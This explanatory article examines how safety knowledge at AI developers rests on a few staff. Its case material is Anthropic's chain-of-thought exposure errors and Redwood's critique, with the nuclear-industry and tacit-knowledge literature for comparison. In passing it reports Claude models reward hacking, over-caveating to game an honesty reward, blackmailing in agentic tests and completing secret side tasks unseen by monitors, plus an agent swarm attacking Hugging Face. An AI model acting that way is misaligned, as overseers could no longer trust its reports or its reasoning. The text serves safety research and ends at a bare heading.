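# Dependence on a Few People for Safety Knowledge at AI Developers

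## What safety staff know about a model, and why some of it stays in their heads

Key-person dependence means that only one person, or a few, can do a task or make a judgement properly. At companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, these tasks include judging whether a new model is safe to release and working out why it misbehaves. Staff who do this work rely on documents, code and test results, but also on things they remember and never wrote down. If they leave, or if they are wrong and nobody else knows enough to notice, the developer loses part of its ability to judge its own models.

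No developer appears to have published a measurement of this dependence. Several publish accounts of what went wrong while they were making a particular model, and these show which facts somebody has to know. The fullest accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so public knowledge of the subject depends heavily on a single company that reports its errors.

### How developers make a model

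Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. For safety, it matters what the developer filtered out of that collection and what slipped through. If a model has already seen the questions of a safety test, a good score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes one defence, in which public test files carry a distinctive run of characters called a canary string, and the developer drops any training document that contains it. Pretraining can also leave habits that appear much later. Anthropic believes pretraining is the root cause of "agentic blackmail", in which Claude models acting as agents in test scenarios threatened people to get their way.

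Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example transcripts. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks in practice environments, and a reward signal scores each attempt so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Both steps involve details that no one could guess from the finished model. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had imitated still earlier ones. According to a footnote in Anthropic's update, this succession goes back to models with "some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". That history is relevant to how far people should trust the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

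They would also want to know what information the reward code could access. Researchers try to keep the chain of thought hidden from it, because a model rewarded or penalized for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. With Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes, all of them in computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether it changed how Mythos Preview reasons. OpenAI made a similar mistake. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that in some OpenAI runs, the language models that scored transcripts could read the reasoning of the models in training.

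The meaning of an evaluation result depends on what the developer has already patched. At one point Claude models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets, which made the models refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the balance without adding any training data on safety research itself. A tester who knows this can take a lower refusal rate as a sign of a real repair. If the company had trained on the requests in the test, the lower rate would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic also left some behaviours alone on purpose, including whistleblowing, because it had not studied the causes closely enough to attempt what it would call a principled fix. A newcomer who didn't know this might take the behaviour for a discovery, or patch it in a way that only hid it.

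The last stage is the decision on release, which the developer explains in a system card, a report on the model's testing, risks and safeguards. Anthropic decided against making Mythos Preview generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Such decisions rest in part on the earlier stages. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the supporting claim that the specific training processes behind its models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown, pervasive misalignment, meaning hidden tendencies to act against the developer's intentions. The claim's reliability is limited by how well its writers know those processes.

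### Three kinds of knowledge

The simplest kind of safety knowledge is what happened during a model's training. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview, midway through RL, had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the team discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the habit formed, and changed the environments that had taught it. This takes only a paragraph to record, but without that record, a researcher who later saw a Claude model adding excessive caveats to an answer would have no reason to suspect an honesty reward.

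Not every such error, though, comes from knowledge that only one person has. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that reward code was reading the chain of thought while it was happening, which is why the error persisted across three models. A handover from a departing employee would not have revealed it, so this kind of problem calls for better checks. The published incidents show how much facts of this kind matter, but they are poor evidence of how many such facts only one person knows, because anything in a public report has already been written down.

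Skill in reading evaluations and internals (the computations inside a trained model and what researchers have learned about them) is harder to write down. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag suspect RL environments, and a person then decides whether each flag is real. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. The company does not say whether the reviewers lacked skill, time or a clear standard. The monitors' results also need interpreting. In a test on a set of realistic reward hacks (tricks that earn the reward without doing the task), a key part of Anthropic's RL monitoring caught about 90% of them. In one miss, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. In another, the monitor classified an illicit use of a tool as inefficiency. Someone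 who remembers those misses will read a clean monitoring report differently.

The top-level judgement in this process is whether the new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such assessments "a function of vibes". Staff gather a great deal of data and then decide. Mowshowitz thinks this mostly produces good decisions, but disputes one of them. This is one outsider's impression, but it seems unlikely that a written rule alone could have produced these decisions.

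The remaining kind is knowledge of who knows what. Psychologists call this transactive memory, a shared system for storing and retrieving information in which each person remembers some things in detail and remembers whom to ask about the rest. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compared it to separate computers that each keep a directory of what the others hold. They tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger, and each pair studied 64 sentences on subjects such as food, history and television without talking. When no subjects were assigned, real couples recalled an average of 31.40 items between them and strangers 27.64. When the experimenters told each person which subjects to remember, strangers recalled 30.14 and real couples 23.75. The assignments apparently interfered with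 a division of labour the couples already had.

The researchers described the unassigned couples' advantage as not particularly robust, and findings about couples may not apply to companies. Still, gaps in the directory are easy to find at a large developer. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which models under test had reached the real internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August only because they were assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, and Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The company blames the search method and the volume of material, but both might have mattered less if it had kept a reliable list of which tests had internet access.

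A plainer case involves the platforms where outside contractors chat with Claude models and rate them. Staff ran these platforms with the filters against bioweapons questions switched off. The company's first Risk Report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to the later correction quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. Some people in the company knew about the platforms, but their knowledge did not reach the people who wrote the risk assessment.

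### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Later writers also use it for knowledge that people use and could put into words but haven't. This wider sense is more useful for an AI developer, because departing employees take their unwritten knowledge with them whether or not they could have written it down. Explicit knowledge is what people have put into documents, code, tests or tools that others can use without their help, and codification is the work of putting it there.

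Whether tacit knowledge can be written down depends on why it is tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds on this basis. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living among others who have it. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his later reply to reviewers, adds that the three usually occur together in any real skill. Relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee".

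Somatic knowledge hardly matters in desk work, but collective knowledge may matter a good deal. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Deciding how much odd behaviour to tolerate in a model looks like a similar judgement, one that researchers learn from each other's reactions to past cases. By contrast, the facts of a model's training history are almost purely relational, and so is much of the directory of who knows what, although a written directory goes out of date.

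Collins writes that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Both happen at AI developers, where haste is another cause. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people with no time to check an environment are unlikely to have had time to write its history. Anthropic also removed text from the public version of the April risk update to protect intellectual property or to prevent misuse. Technical employees could generally read the full version, so this secrecy kept information from outsiders more than from colleagues.

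The subtlest of these causes, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences", is that people don't realize what others don't know. A specialist in chain-of-thought monitoring may think the goal of keeping the chain of thought away from training is too obvious to mention, while an engineer building an office-task environment may never have heard of it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an older exposure, in Claude Opus 4, which seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to adopt this goal. The same essay estimates that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the later 8% error, provided that someone had told the inspector about the goal.

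Experience can mislead people about how much knowledge could be written down. Collins observes that until someone makes relational knowledge explicit, it seems like the other kinds of tacit knowledge, because the only way to get it is to spend time with a person who has it. This was true of much of what the laser builders in Collins's early fieldwork knew. So when new staff report that they learned the job entirely by talking to two senior colleagues, it may be that the job can't be taught on paper, or that nobody has tried.

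### How knowledge gathers in a few heads

Knowledge can become concentrated in a few people without anyone deciding that it should. Early employees write the first training code and monitors, and they remember why they built them that way. Anthropic began building its tools for catching bad behaviour in RL at the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Staff had detected that model's tendency to reward hack only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment. Someone who joins today works with the review without having seen the failures that shaped it. When Anthropic traced how the chain of thought had leaked into training, it found several misconfigurations and then further problems that it described as "born from messy code accumulating over time". Other staff can read old code, but the people who wrote it tend to be the only ones who know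 the reasons for it.

As a team grows, the people who remember its early decisions become a smaller share of it. A hypothetical team of ten that doubles in size every year has eighty members after three years. If a quarter of the remaining original members leave each year, about four are left. Only one person in twenty can then say why the first monitors work as they do, even though nobody has withheld that knowledge. Software researchers measure this kind of risk by the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project.

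Specialisation ties each fact to the person who owns that part of the system, and it can leave facts about the whole system with no owner. In an appendix labelled as wild speculation, Redwood Research guesses that this lay behind the repeated exposures at Anthropic: many groups were building environments in parallel, each could make the same mistake, and nobody was responsible for making sure that none did. Anthropic's later repairs are consistent with this guess but don't prove it. The company froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 while it caught up on checks that deadlines had squeezed out. It wrote a common specification for rewards and environments, and required every fixed environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

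Habit also keeps knowledge in a few people's heads. According to Wegner and colleagues, people expect a subject to be remembered by whoever agreed to look after it, seems more expert in it, or had the information first, for the longest time or most recently. Everyone else then stops trying to remember it. In a laboratory, this would mean that questions about a training run go to the person who answered the last one. That person learns a little more from each question, and colleagues get used to asking. The arrangement is efficient only while that person is available.

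Replacements are also scarce, at least for people who build models. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist repeats a technologist's remark that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. The figure is hearsay, old by the field's standards, and about building models rather than judging their safety. The reasoning behind it is more convincing: no company can quickly hire a substitute for a job that takes doctoral-level training and experience with computing clusters that few organisations own.

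### Four views of what to do

People who accept most of this description still disagree about the remedy. Some think developers can write down most of what matters, and should do so and train a second expert in the rest. Others think the most valuable knowledge passes only between people who work side by side, so documents give a false sense of safety. A third view, familiar in security work, is that sharing knowledge widely helps thieves and rivals, so a developer should keep its most sensitive knowledge within small groups even if it then depends on them. The newest view is that AI systems with access to a company's code, logs and messages will hold the knowledge and supply it to anyone who asks.

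Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for documentation is strong if most unwritten safety knowledge is relational in Collins's sense, whereas mostly collective knowledge would favour apprenticeship. The value of either remedy depends on how few people hold the knowledge and how badly organisations fare when those people leave. The argument for small groups depends on whether sharing knowledge inside a company makes leaks more likely, and on how often a small group is wrong with nobody placed to correct it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". But keeping an accurate memory of a training run is a smaller job than replacing the scientist who ran it. Even a model able to store the history of its own training might not be trustworthy enough to keep it.

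## The case for writing it down and training second experts

Nuclear plants and airlines assume that any employee will eventually be absent, make a mistake or leave, and they plan for it. An airliner carries two pilots, either of whom can land it. A reactor has several licensed crews who train on simulators and follow the same written procedures. Some nuclear operators also score each job by how much knowledge would be lost if its holder left. Engineers call this kind of backup redundancy. For knowledge, it means that at least one other person, document or tool can do what a key person does.

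Supporters of documentation and second experts want AI developers to work the same way. They consider it a defect in the company if only one researcher can interpret a safety test, however good that researcher is.

### How dependence causes harm

The most familiar harm comes when the expert leaves. While someone who remembers Mythos Preview's honesty reward is still on staff, a colleague who sees needless disclaimers in a later model can get the explanation in five minutes. Once that person has left, the colleague may spend weeks on the question or wrongly conclude that the new model is just cautious. Such mistakes appear months after the departure, when nobody is likely to connect the two.

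An expert who stays and is wrong can do more damage than one who leaves, because colleagues go on trusting the answers. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented case. During the launch on 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers studying the strike wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but a manager cancelled the request. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), managers relied on the informal opinion of one engineer, Calvin Schomburg, whom they considered an expert on the shuttle's heat protection. Schomburg told them that the strike should not be a problem. His expertise was in the heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the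 foam had made, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The managers could also have asked a team of engineers who were assessing the damage, but the board found that an "informal chain of command" shaped the outcome. It also found that managers expected the worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The team's analysis had a weakness too, because the engineer who ran the damage model had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced analysts in California, where Boeing had done this work until moving it to Houston. Columbia therefore supports the case for second experts, with the qualification that they need the standing to overrule the first, which NASA's lacked. A developer gains little from training a deputy for its leading evaluator if managers still ask only the evaluator.

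Harm can also arise when each person knows only part of the problem. For example, one engineer knows which text the reward code reads, and a colleague on another team knows that the company will later treat the chain of thought as evidence about the model's intentions. Neither has made a mistake that the other could point out, because the danger comes from how the reward code and that later use interact.

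Finally, an incident may unfold before the one person who could diagnose it can respond. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described a small example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). While a language model was learning from human ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the text people liked least received the highest reward. The raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to halt a run. With that permission, a rater who didn't understand the bug could still stop the run until someone who did was available.

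### The exposed chains of thought at Anthropic

The best public evidence from inside an AI developer comes from Anthropic's repeated failure to keep Claude models' reasoning away from the reward signal. This first happened with Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic apparently had not yet decided whether to avoid such training. Redwood Research credits Anthropic and METR with later clearing the matter up.

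On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. But when it released Claude Opus 4.6 two months later, it disclosed in the system card that a technical error had exposed some of the model's reasoning to the oversight signal. According to Redwood, the error affected less than 0.01% of samples, though these were concentrated near the end of training, where they may have had more influence on the finished model.

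The staff who found the small leak in Opus 4.6 missed a much larger fault of the same kind in the same model. That error later exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, and Anthropic disclosed it only in April 2026. Mythos Preview was still partway through RL in February, when Anthropic disclosed the small leak, so a wider search then might have spared some of its training. Redwood's main criticism is that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to rework its process, at least for this type of error.

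Anthropic also made, and disclosed, a deliberate exception to its practice. Some of the filters that selected older models' transcripts for Mythos Preview to imitate could read the reasoning in those transcripts. People assessing the model can allow for this exception because they know about it.

### How an unknown exposure misleads a safety assessment

Suppose an assessor reads many transcripts and finds no sign that the model planned to cheat. Either the model doesn't make such plans, or it does and has learned not to write them down. The transcripts can help distinguish these possibilities only if training never favoured innocent-looking reasoning.

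Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has bad intentions, and that the transcripts would reveal such intentions 90% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the suspicion to about 1%. But if training has taught the model to keep its reasoning clean, so that the transcripts would reveal bad intentions only 30% of the time, finding nothing should lower the suspicion only to about 7%. An assessor who has not heard about the training will report about 1% instead of 7%, even after reading every transcript correctly.

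Redwood points out that the mistake can also mislead staff who catch a model misbehaving, because they might read its harmless-sounding reasoning and wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour wasn't malicious. Because new Claude models begin by imitating transcripts from old ones, some of the disguised reasoning could also pass to models the mistake did not directly affect.

Two of Anthropic's measurements show where this would matter. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models almost never succeeded when they wrote long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic considers it plausible that the training error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. Someone who didn't know about the error would naturally attribute the whole increase to greater capability. Anthropic also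 has an internal monitor that reads the model's reasoning and answers. Using the reasoning alone, it flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations that researchers had picked for their stealthiness. That rate can be expected to hold only for models that write down what they are doing about as openly as the ones in the test.

The size of the exposures' effect on the models is uncertain. Reward code that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total will ignore any reasoning it receives. A preference model, which scores responses roughly as people would, might mark down a stated intention to cheat, and Anthropic acknowledges that preference models received the reasoning in some cases. Redwood's essay includes a guess that Claude models reveal noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but that these accidental exposures are not the main cause. The essay suggests it is likelier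 that Claude models sometimes think in the visible answer, which training does score, and carry the resulting habits back into their private reasoning.

Redwood points out that Anthropic did not rely much on a readable chain of thought when it argued that Mythos Preview posed little risk, which makes the example look less like a near-disaster. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in any frontier model to give a complete account of its reasoning, and it relied more on other evidence, such as how the model behaved in real internal use. Redwood therefore does not take the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company is more careful with the parts of its plan that matter more. That seems fair, but the criticism of the process still holds. Anthropic itself conceded that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security showed "a standard of rigor that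 would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### What prevention would have cost

Redwood estimates that noticing the larger fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before any model trained on them would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood is an outsider and made these estimates in hindsight, but arithmetic supports the first. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. An inspector who read that many episodes and knew what to look for would almost certainly have found the problem.

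The same inspection would have been nearly useless against the earlier, smaller fault. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 samples have about a 1% chance of including a faulty one, and an inspector would need roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance. Redwood has a better method for rare faults like this. A program takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought, and reruns the reward function. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward depends on the chain of thought. The program can repeat this test on far more episodes than a person could inspect.

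This test is a good example of what supporters of codification want. It turns an expert's concern, that reasoning should stay out of the reward, into a tool that works without the expert, and the person running it doesn't need to know how each environment was made. As is usual with such tools, it catches only an error that somebody has already thought of, so finding a new kind of leak would still require a person able to imagine it.

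### Robinson's appeal to the nuclear industry

The comparison with nuclear power reached a wide audience in October 2026, when David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Robinson had led transparency work on the company's safety team and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. His essay criticized OpenAI's practice of looking for problems and strengthening its safeguards in response, which the company calls iterative deployment and Robinson calls trial and error. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was the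 attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In the essay, Robinson describes former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", as Constantin reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), but says the company is rushing from one launch to the next and cannot take enough care. Robinson proposes copying nuclear plants and aviation, with layers of redundant safeguards and slow planning, so that "the occasional and inevitable human error does not open a door ...", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Robinson believes that AI companies do not know how to work like this and that people in other industries do.

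In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The spokesperson also said it is keeping its models' abilities within the limits of what it can handle safely. The company had some evidence to support this. Constantin notes that in the same week it shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its own safety tests. Outside testers and better monitoring are extra layers of roughly the sort that Robinson wanted, but they do not slow the company down or directly increase the number of employees who understand how a given model was developed.

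Robinson's argument is about human error in general, but it also applies to key-person dependence, because if only one person can make a judgement, there is no backup when that person is wrong. After three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny. This suggests that few people at OpenAI can explain from memory why the company made a safety decision four or five years ago. It does not measure turnover, since fast hiring can produce the same result even if few people leave.

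The nuclear comparison has limits that Robinson's supporters should address. A power station runs much the same design for decades, so a good manual stays useful and a second operator can learn the plant thoroughly. AI developers change their training methods from one model to the next, so a description of last year's reward code may already be wrong. Physicists also understand a reactor's core far better than anyone understands the inside of a large neural network. The nuclear practices that transfer most easily are those that don't depend on a stable design, such as requiring a second person to approve a risky step and giving junior staff the authority to stop work.

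### Concentrated knowledge or scattered knowledge

The Anthropic errors support training second experts less than they first appear to. If every team that built environments had trained a deputy, the deputies would not have known that reward code could read the chain of thought either. Redwood's guess that no one was responsible for the whole describes scattered knowledge and unclear responsibility. Columbia also partly weakens the case for second experts, because engineers were worried and the organisation gave their concerns too little weight.

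A shortage of written material does not explain the errors either. Anthropic had stated its practice publicly in December 2025, and it logs every episode of reinforcement learning, so staff already had evidence of the fault. But the company had no person or program assigned to compare the stated practice with the logs. This is a problem for supporters of documentation, because a developer could write down everything it knows and still make the same mistake.

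There are also some gaps in knowledge that no colleague can fill. When Anthropic first let its own staff use Mythos Preview, it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed", according to a passage in the system card that its risk update repeats. Loosely similar behaviour during training had raised some concern, but staff could not tell how it would carry over to real work. A second expert looking at the same evidence would probably have been unsure too.

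Still, there is some evidence that a second look helps when it is independent of the first. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. None was as severe as those it already knew about, and Anthropic has patched some of them. In another exercise, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code once it had worked for several sessions from the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit, its main investigation of a model's behaviour before release, missed the problem, but its monitoring caught it. In both cases a second person or method found something the first had missed, although both examples come from Anthropic's own account and neither is a controlled comparison.

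A second reviewer adds more protection when their errors are independent of the first's. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of all problems, independently, only one problem in 25 gets past both. If the second reviewer learned everything from the first, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the figure could stay close to one in five. This complicates succession planning, which means naming and preparing replacements before key roles fall vacant. A deputy who has spent a year working closely with the expert is well placed to take over, but for the same reason may be poorly placed to notice when the expert is wrong. A developer that wants protection against both the expert's departure and mistakes may need to prepare a successor within the team and have someone outside it review the expert's work.

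The remedy should therefore depend on the harm. If the risk is that experts leave, a developer needs a record of what happened in training and why, and someone else who has used that record to do the work. If the risk is that an expert makes a mistake, it needs a second person who judges independently and whose objection actually delays a decision. If each team knows only a part, it needs a named owner for the whole question, such as whether any reward function can read the chain of thought, and an automatic test that the owner runs on every environment. If problems could develop faster than the experts can respond, it needs enough trained people to cover nights and holidays, and it needs to let others stop a run. Anthropic's process changes in 2026 mostly address the third problem, knowledge split between teams, which fits the errors it found.

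These measures also differ greatly in the effort they take. Redwood's figure of a couple of person-weeks covers only an automatic check for one known fault. A second person able to judge whether a strange new model is safe to release may need years of experience, and the company will always be tempted to put that person on the next launch. The case is therefore easiest to accept for records, tests and clear ownership, which would have been worth the effort even for an error that did little harm. The case for second experts rests on the rarer and larger mistakes that no one has yet written a test for. A developer that has only a few second experts should place them where one person's opinion now decides whether a model is released.

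## The case that such knowledge passes only from person to person

Some sociologists of science doubt that any written record is good enough to teach a capable newcomer difficult technical work after the expert has left. They think such skill passes between people who work side by side. The evidence comes from physics laboratories and nuclear weapons plants, where capable people worked from written accounts and could not get the results that others had got. If the sociologists are right, an organisation that wants to keep such skill must hold on to experienced staff, let them overlap with their successors, and give the successors real work to practise on.

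### Seven laboratories and a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to run above about half that pressure. The device was small, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill reached Britain, where seven laboratories had built the laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique on. The laser suited the question because whether a laboratory's laser worked left little doubt about whether people there had learned the skill.

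Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that had already built a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In two cases people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and they failed. Of the 12 main transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long period.

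The written accounts fell short partly because their writers did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores charge. Someone working only from the circuit diagram, which correctly shows how the parts connect but not where to put them, naturally places the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long, which slows the surge of current, and the laser doesn't work. A builder who has visited a working laboratory makes a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

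Written information could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. The recipients found them impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins thought that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

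Even visits often failed at first, because the people giving the advice did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder had four theories of how the device worked, and they contradicted each other. A British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up. Only previous experience once allowed a member of the Canadian laboratory to see that another group's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer, which people at the time thought unimportant.

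Some of these failures, however, happened because scientists chose to withhold information. They published the early articles mainly to establish who had been first. According to a member of the Canadian laboratory, what people published was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they already knew to ask about. Near the end of the study, a much fuller article appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first phoned its authors to check the measurements. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed, so the study does not show how much a thorough document could have taught. Collins also warned that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find unwritten skill.

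### A measurement that took twenty years to repeat

Secrecy among rivals matters less in a later case. Around 1980, physicists at Moscow State University measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) explains that the experimenter sets a small cylinder of sapphire vibrating and times how long it rings. The support must take almost no energy from the crystal, or the ringing stops early and the measured quality factor is too low. The Russians reported very long ringing times, and Western laboratories could not match them until the summer of 1999.

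Collins did fieldwork in the United States and watched researchers at Glasgow University attempt the measurement. Small details of technique affected the result, including the grease on the thread that held the crystal. One Russian method was to grease the thread by drawing it across the bridge of the nose. A description of the apparatus could easily omit this detail, though it takes only one sentence to write down once somebody has pointed it out.

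Personal contact also helped by giving the Western scientists reason to trust the Russian results. When a laboratory fails to repeat a measurement, it may lack the skill, or the original may be wrong. A group that suspects an error will stop trying sooner. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay, and suggests that experimenters also state in their written reports how hard the result was to obtain, so that readers who know the experts needed months do not give up after a week. AI evaluators could easily do the same by recording how many versions of a test they discarded before they trusted one.

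### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In the laser and sapphire cases, somebody still had the skill and could teach it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nobody did, nuclear weapons could in a limited sense be uninvented, because designing them depends partly on knowledge that exists in people and not in equations or diagrams. Designers acquire it by practising and by working with older designers. If countries stopped designing weapons and trained no new designers, that knowledge would disappear as the old ones died. A country that later wanted the weapons back would still have its physics textbooks, but it would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

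Their evidence was the history of how the weapons spread and the recollections of people who had designed them. The designers said that computer calculations left important questions open, and that people developed judgement by seeing test explosions confirm or contradict their predictions. More recent interviews support this. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories said that confidence in the American stockpile ultimately depends on the expert judgement of its scientists. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the agency responsible for US warheads, said that the remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus", and that most of them could retire the next day. All these people had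 an interest in keeping weapons designers employed, so their testimony is not neutral.

The historical evidence is hard to interpret as well. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier an attempt at a complete description of the Nagasaki bomb, including a detailed diagram, in June 1945, before the United States dropped it. The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until August 1949. The delay fits the idea that a description is not enough, but the Soviet programme also had to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

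An American experiment in the 1960s supports the opposite view. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how Livermore recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but did not have to build it, and the laser study suggests that much of the unwritten skill lies in building. Still, the result shows that able people can recover a good deal of knowledge without a teacher. Complete losses also seem rare. *Technically Lost*, by criticalmaas, reports the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois's argument that few technologies have ever flourished, disappeared and never been recovered or equalled.

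So the usual result of losing experts is probably delay and expense, and a permanent loss of knowledge is much less likely. Such a delay can be desirable when a country has given up nuclear weapons, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament harder to reverse. An AI developer that releases several models a year and needs twelve months to relearn a skill would have to judge several models without it.

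Organisations that restart old production usually rely on both documents and people. Los Alamos National Laboratory has been preparing to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, which the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado used to make. Staff moved hundreds of boxes of the plant's records and began to digitise them. At one point, according to the laboratory, they could quickly retrieve about a quarter of the technical reports electronically. The laboratory has also drawn on former Rocky Flats workers, including Cameron Freiboth, an engineer who spent 18 years at the plant.

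### Fogbank

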